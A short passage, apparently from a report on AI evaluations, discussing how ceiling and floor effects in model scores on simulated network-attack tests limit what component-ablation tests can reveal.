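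The gap between models also depends on the test. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on the other evaluator's test, Zero Energy. A component test on Irregular's simulations would therefore have almost no room to show a gain. On Zero Energy, a component test could show a large gain for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds there, so testing it could show only losses from removing a component or savings in time and cost.
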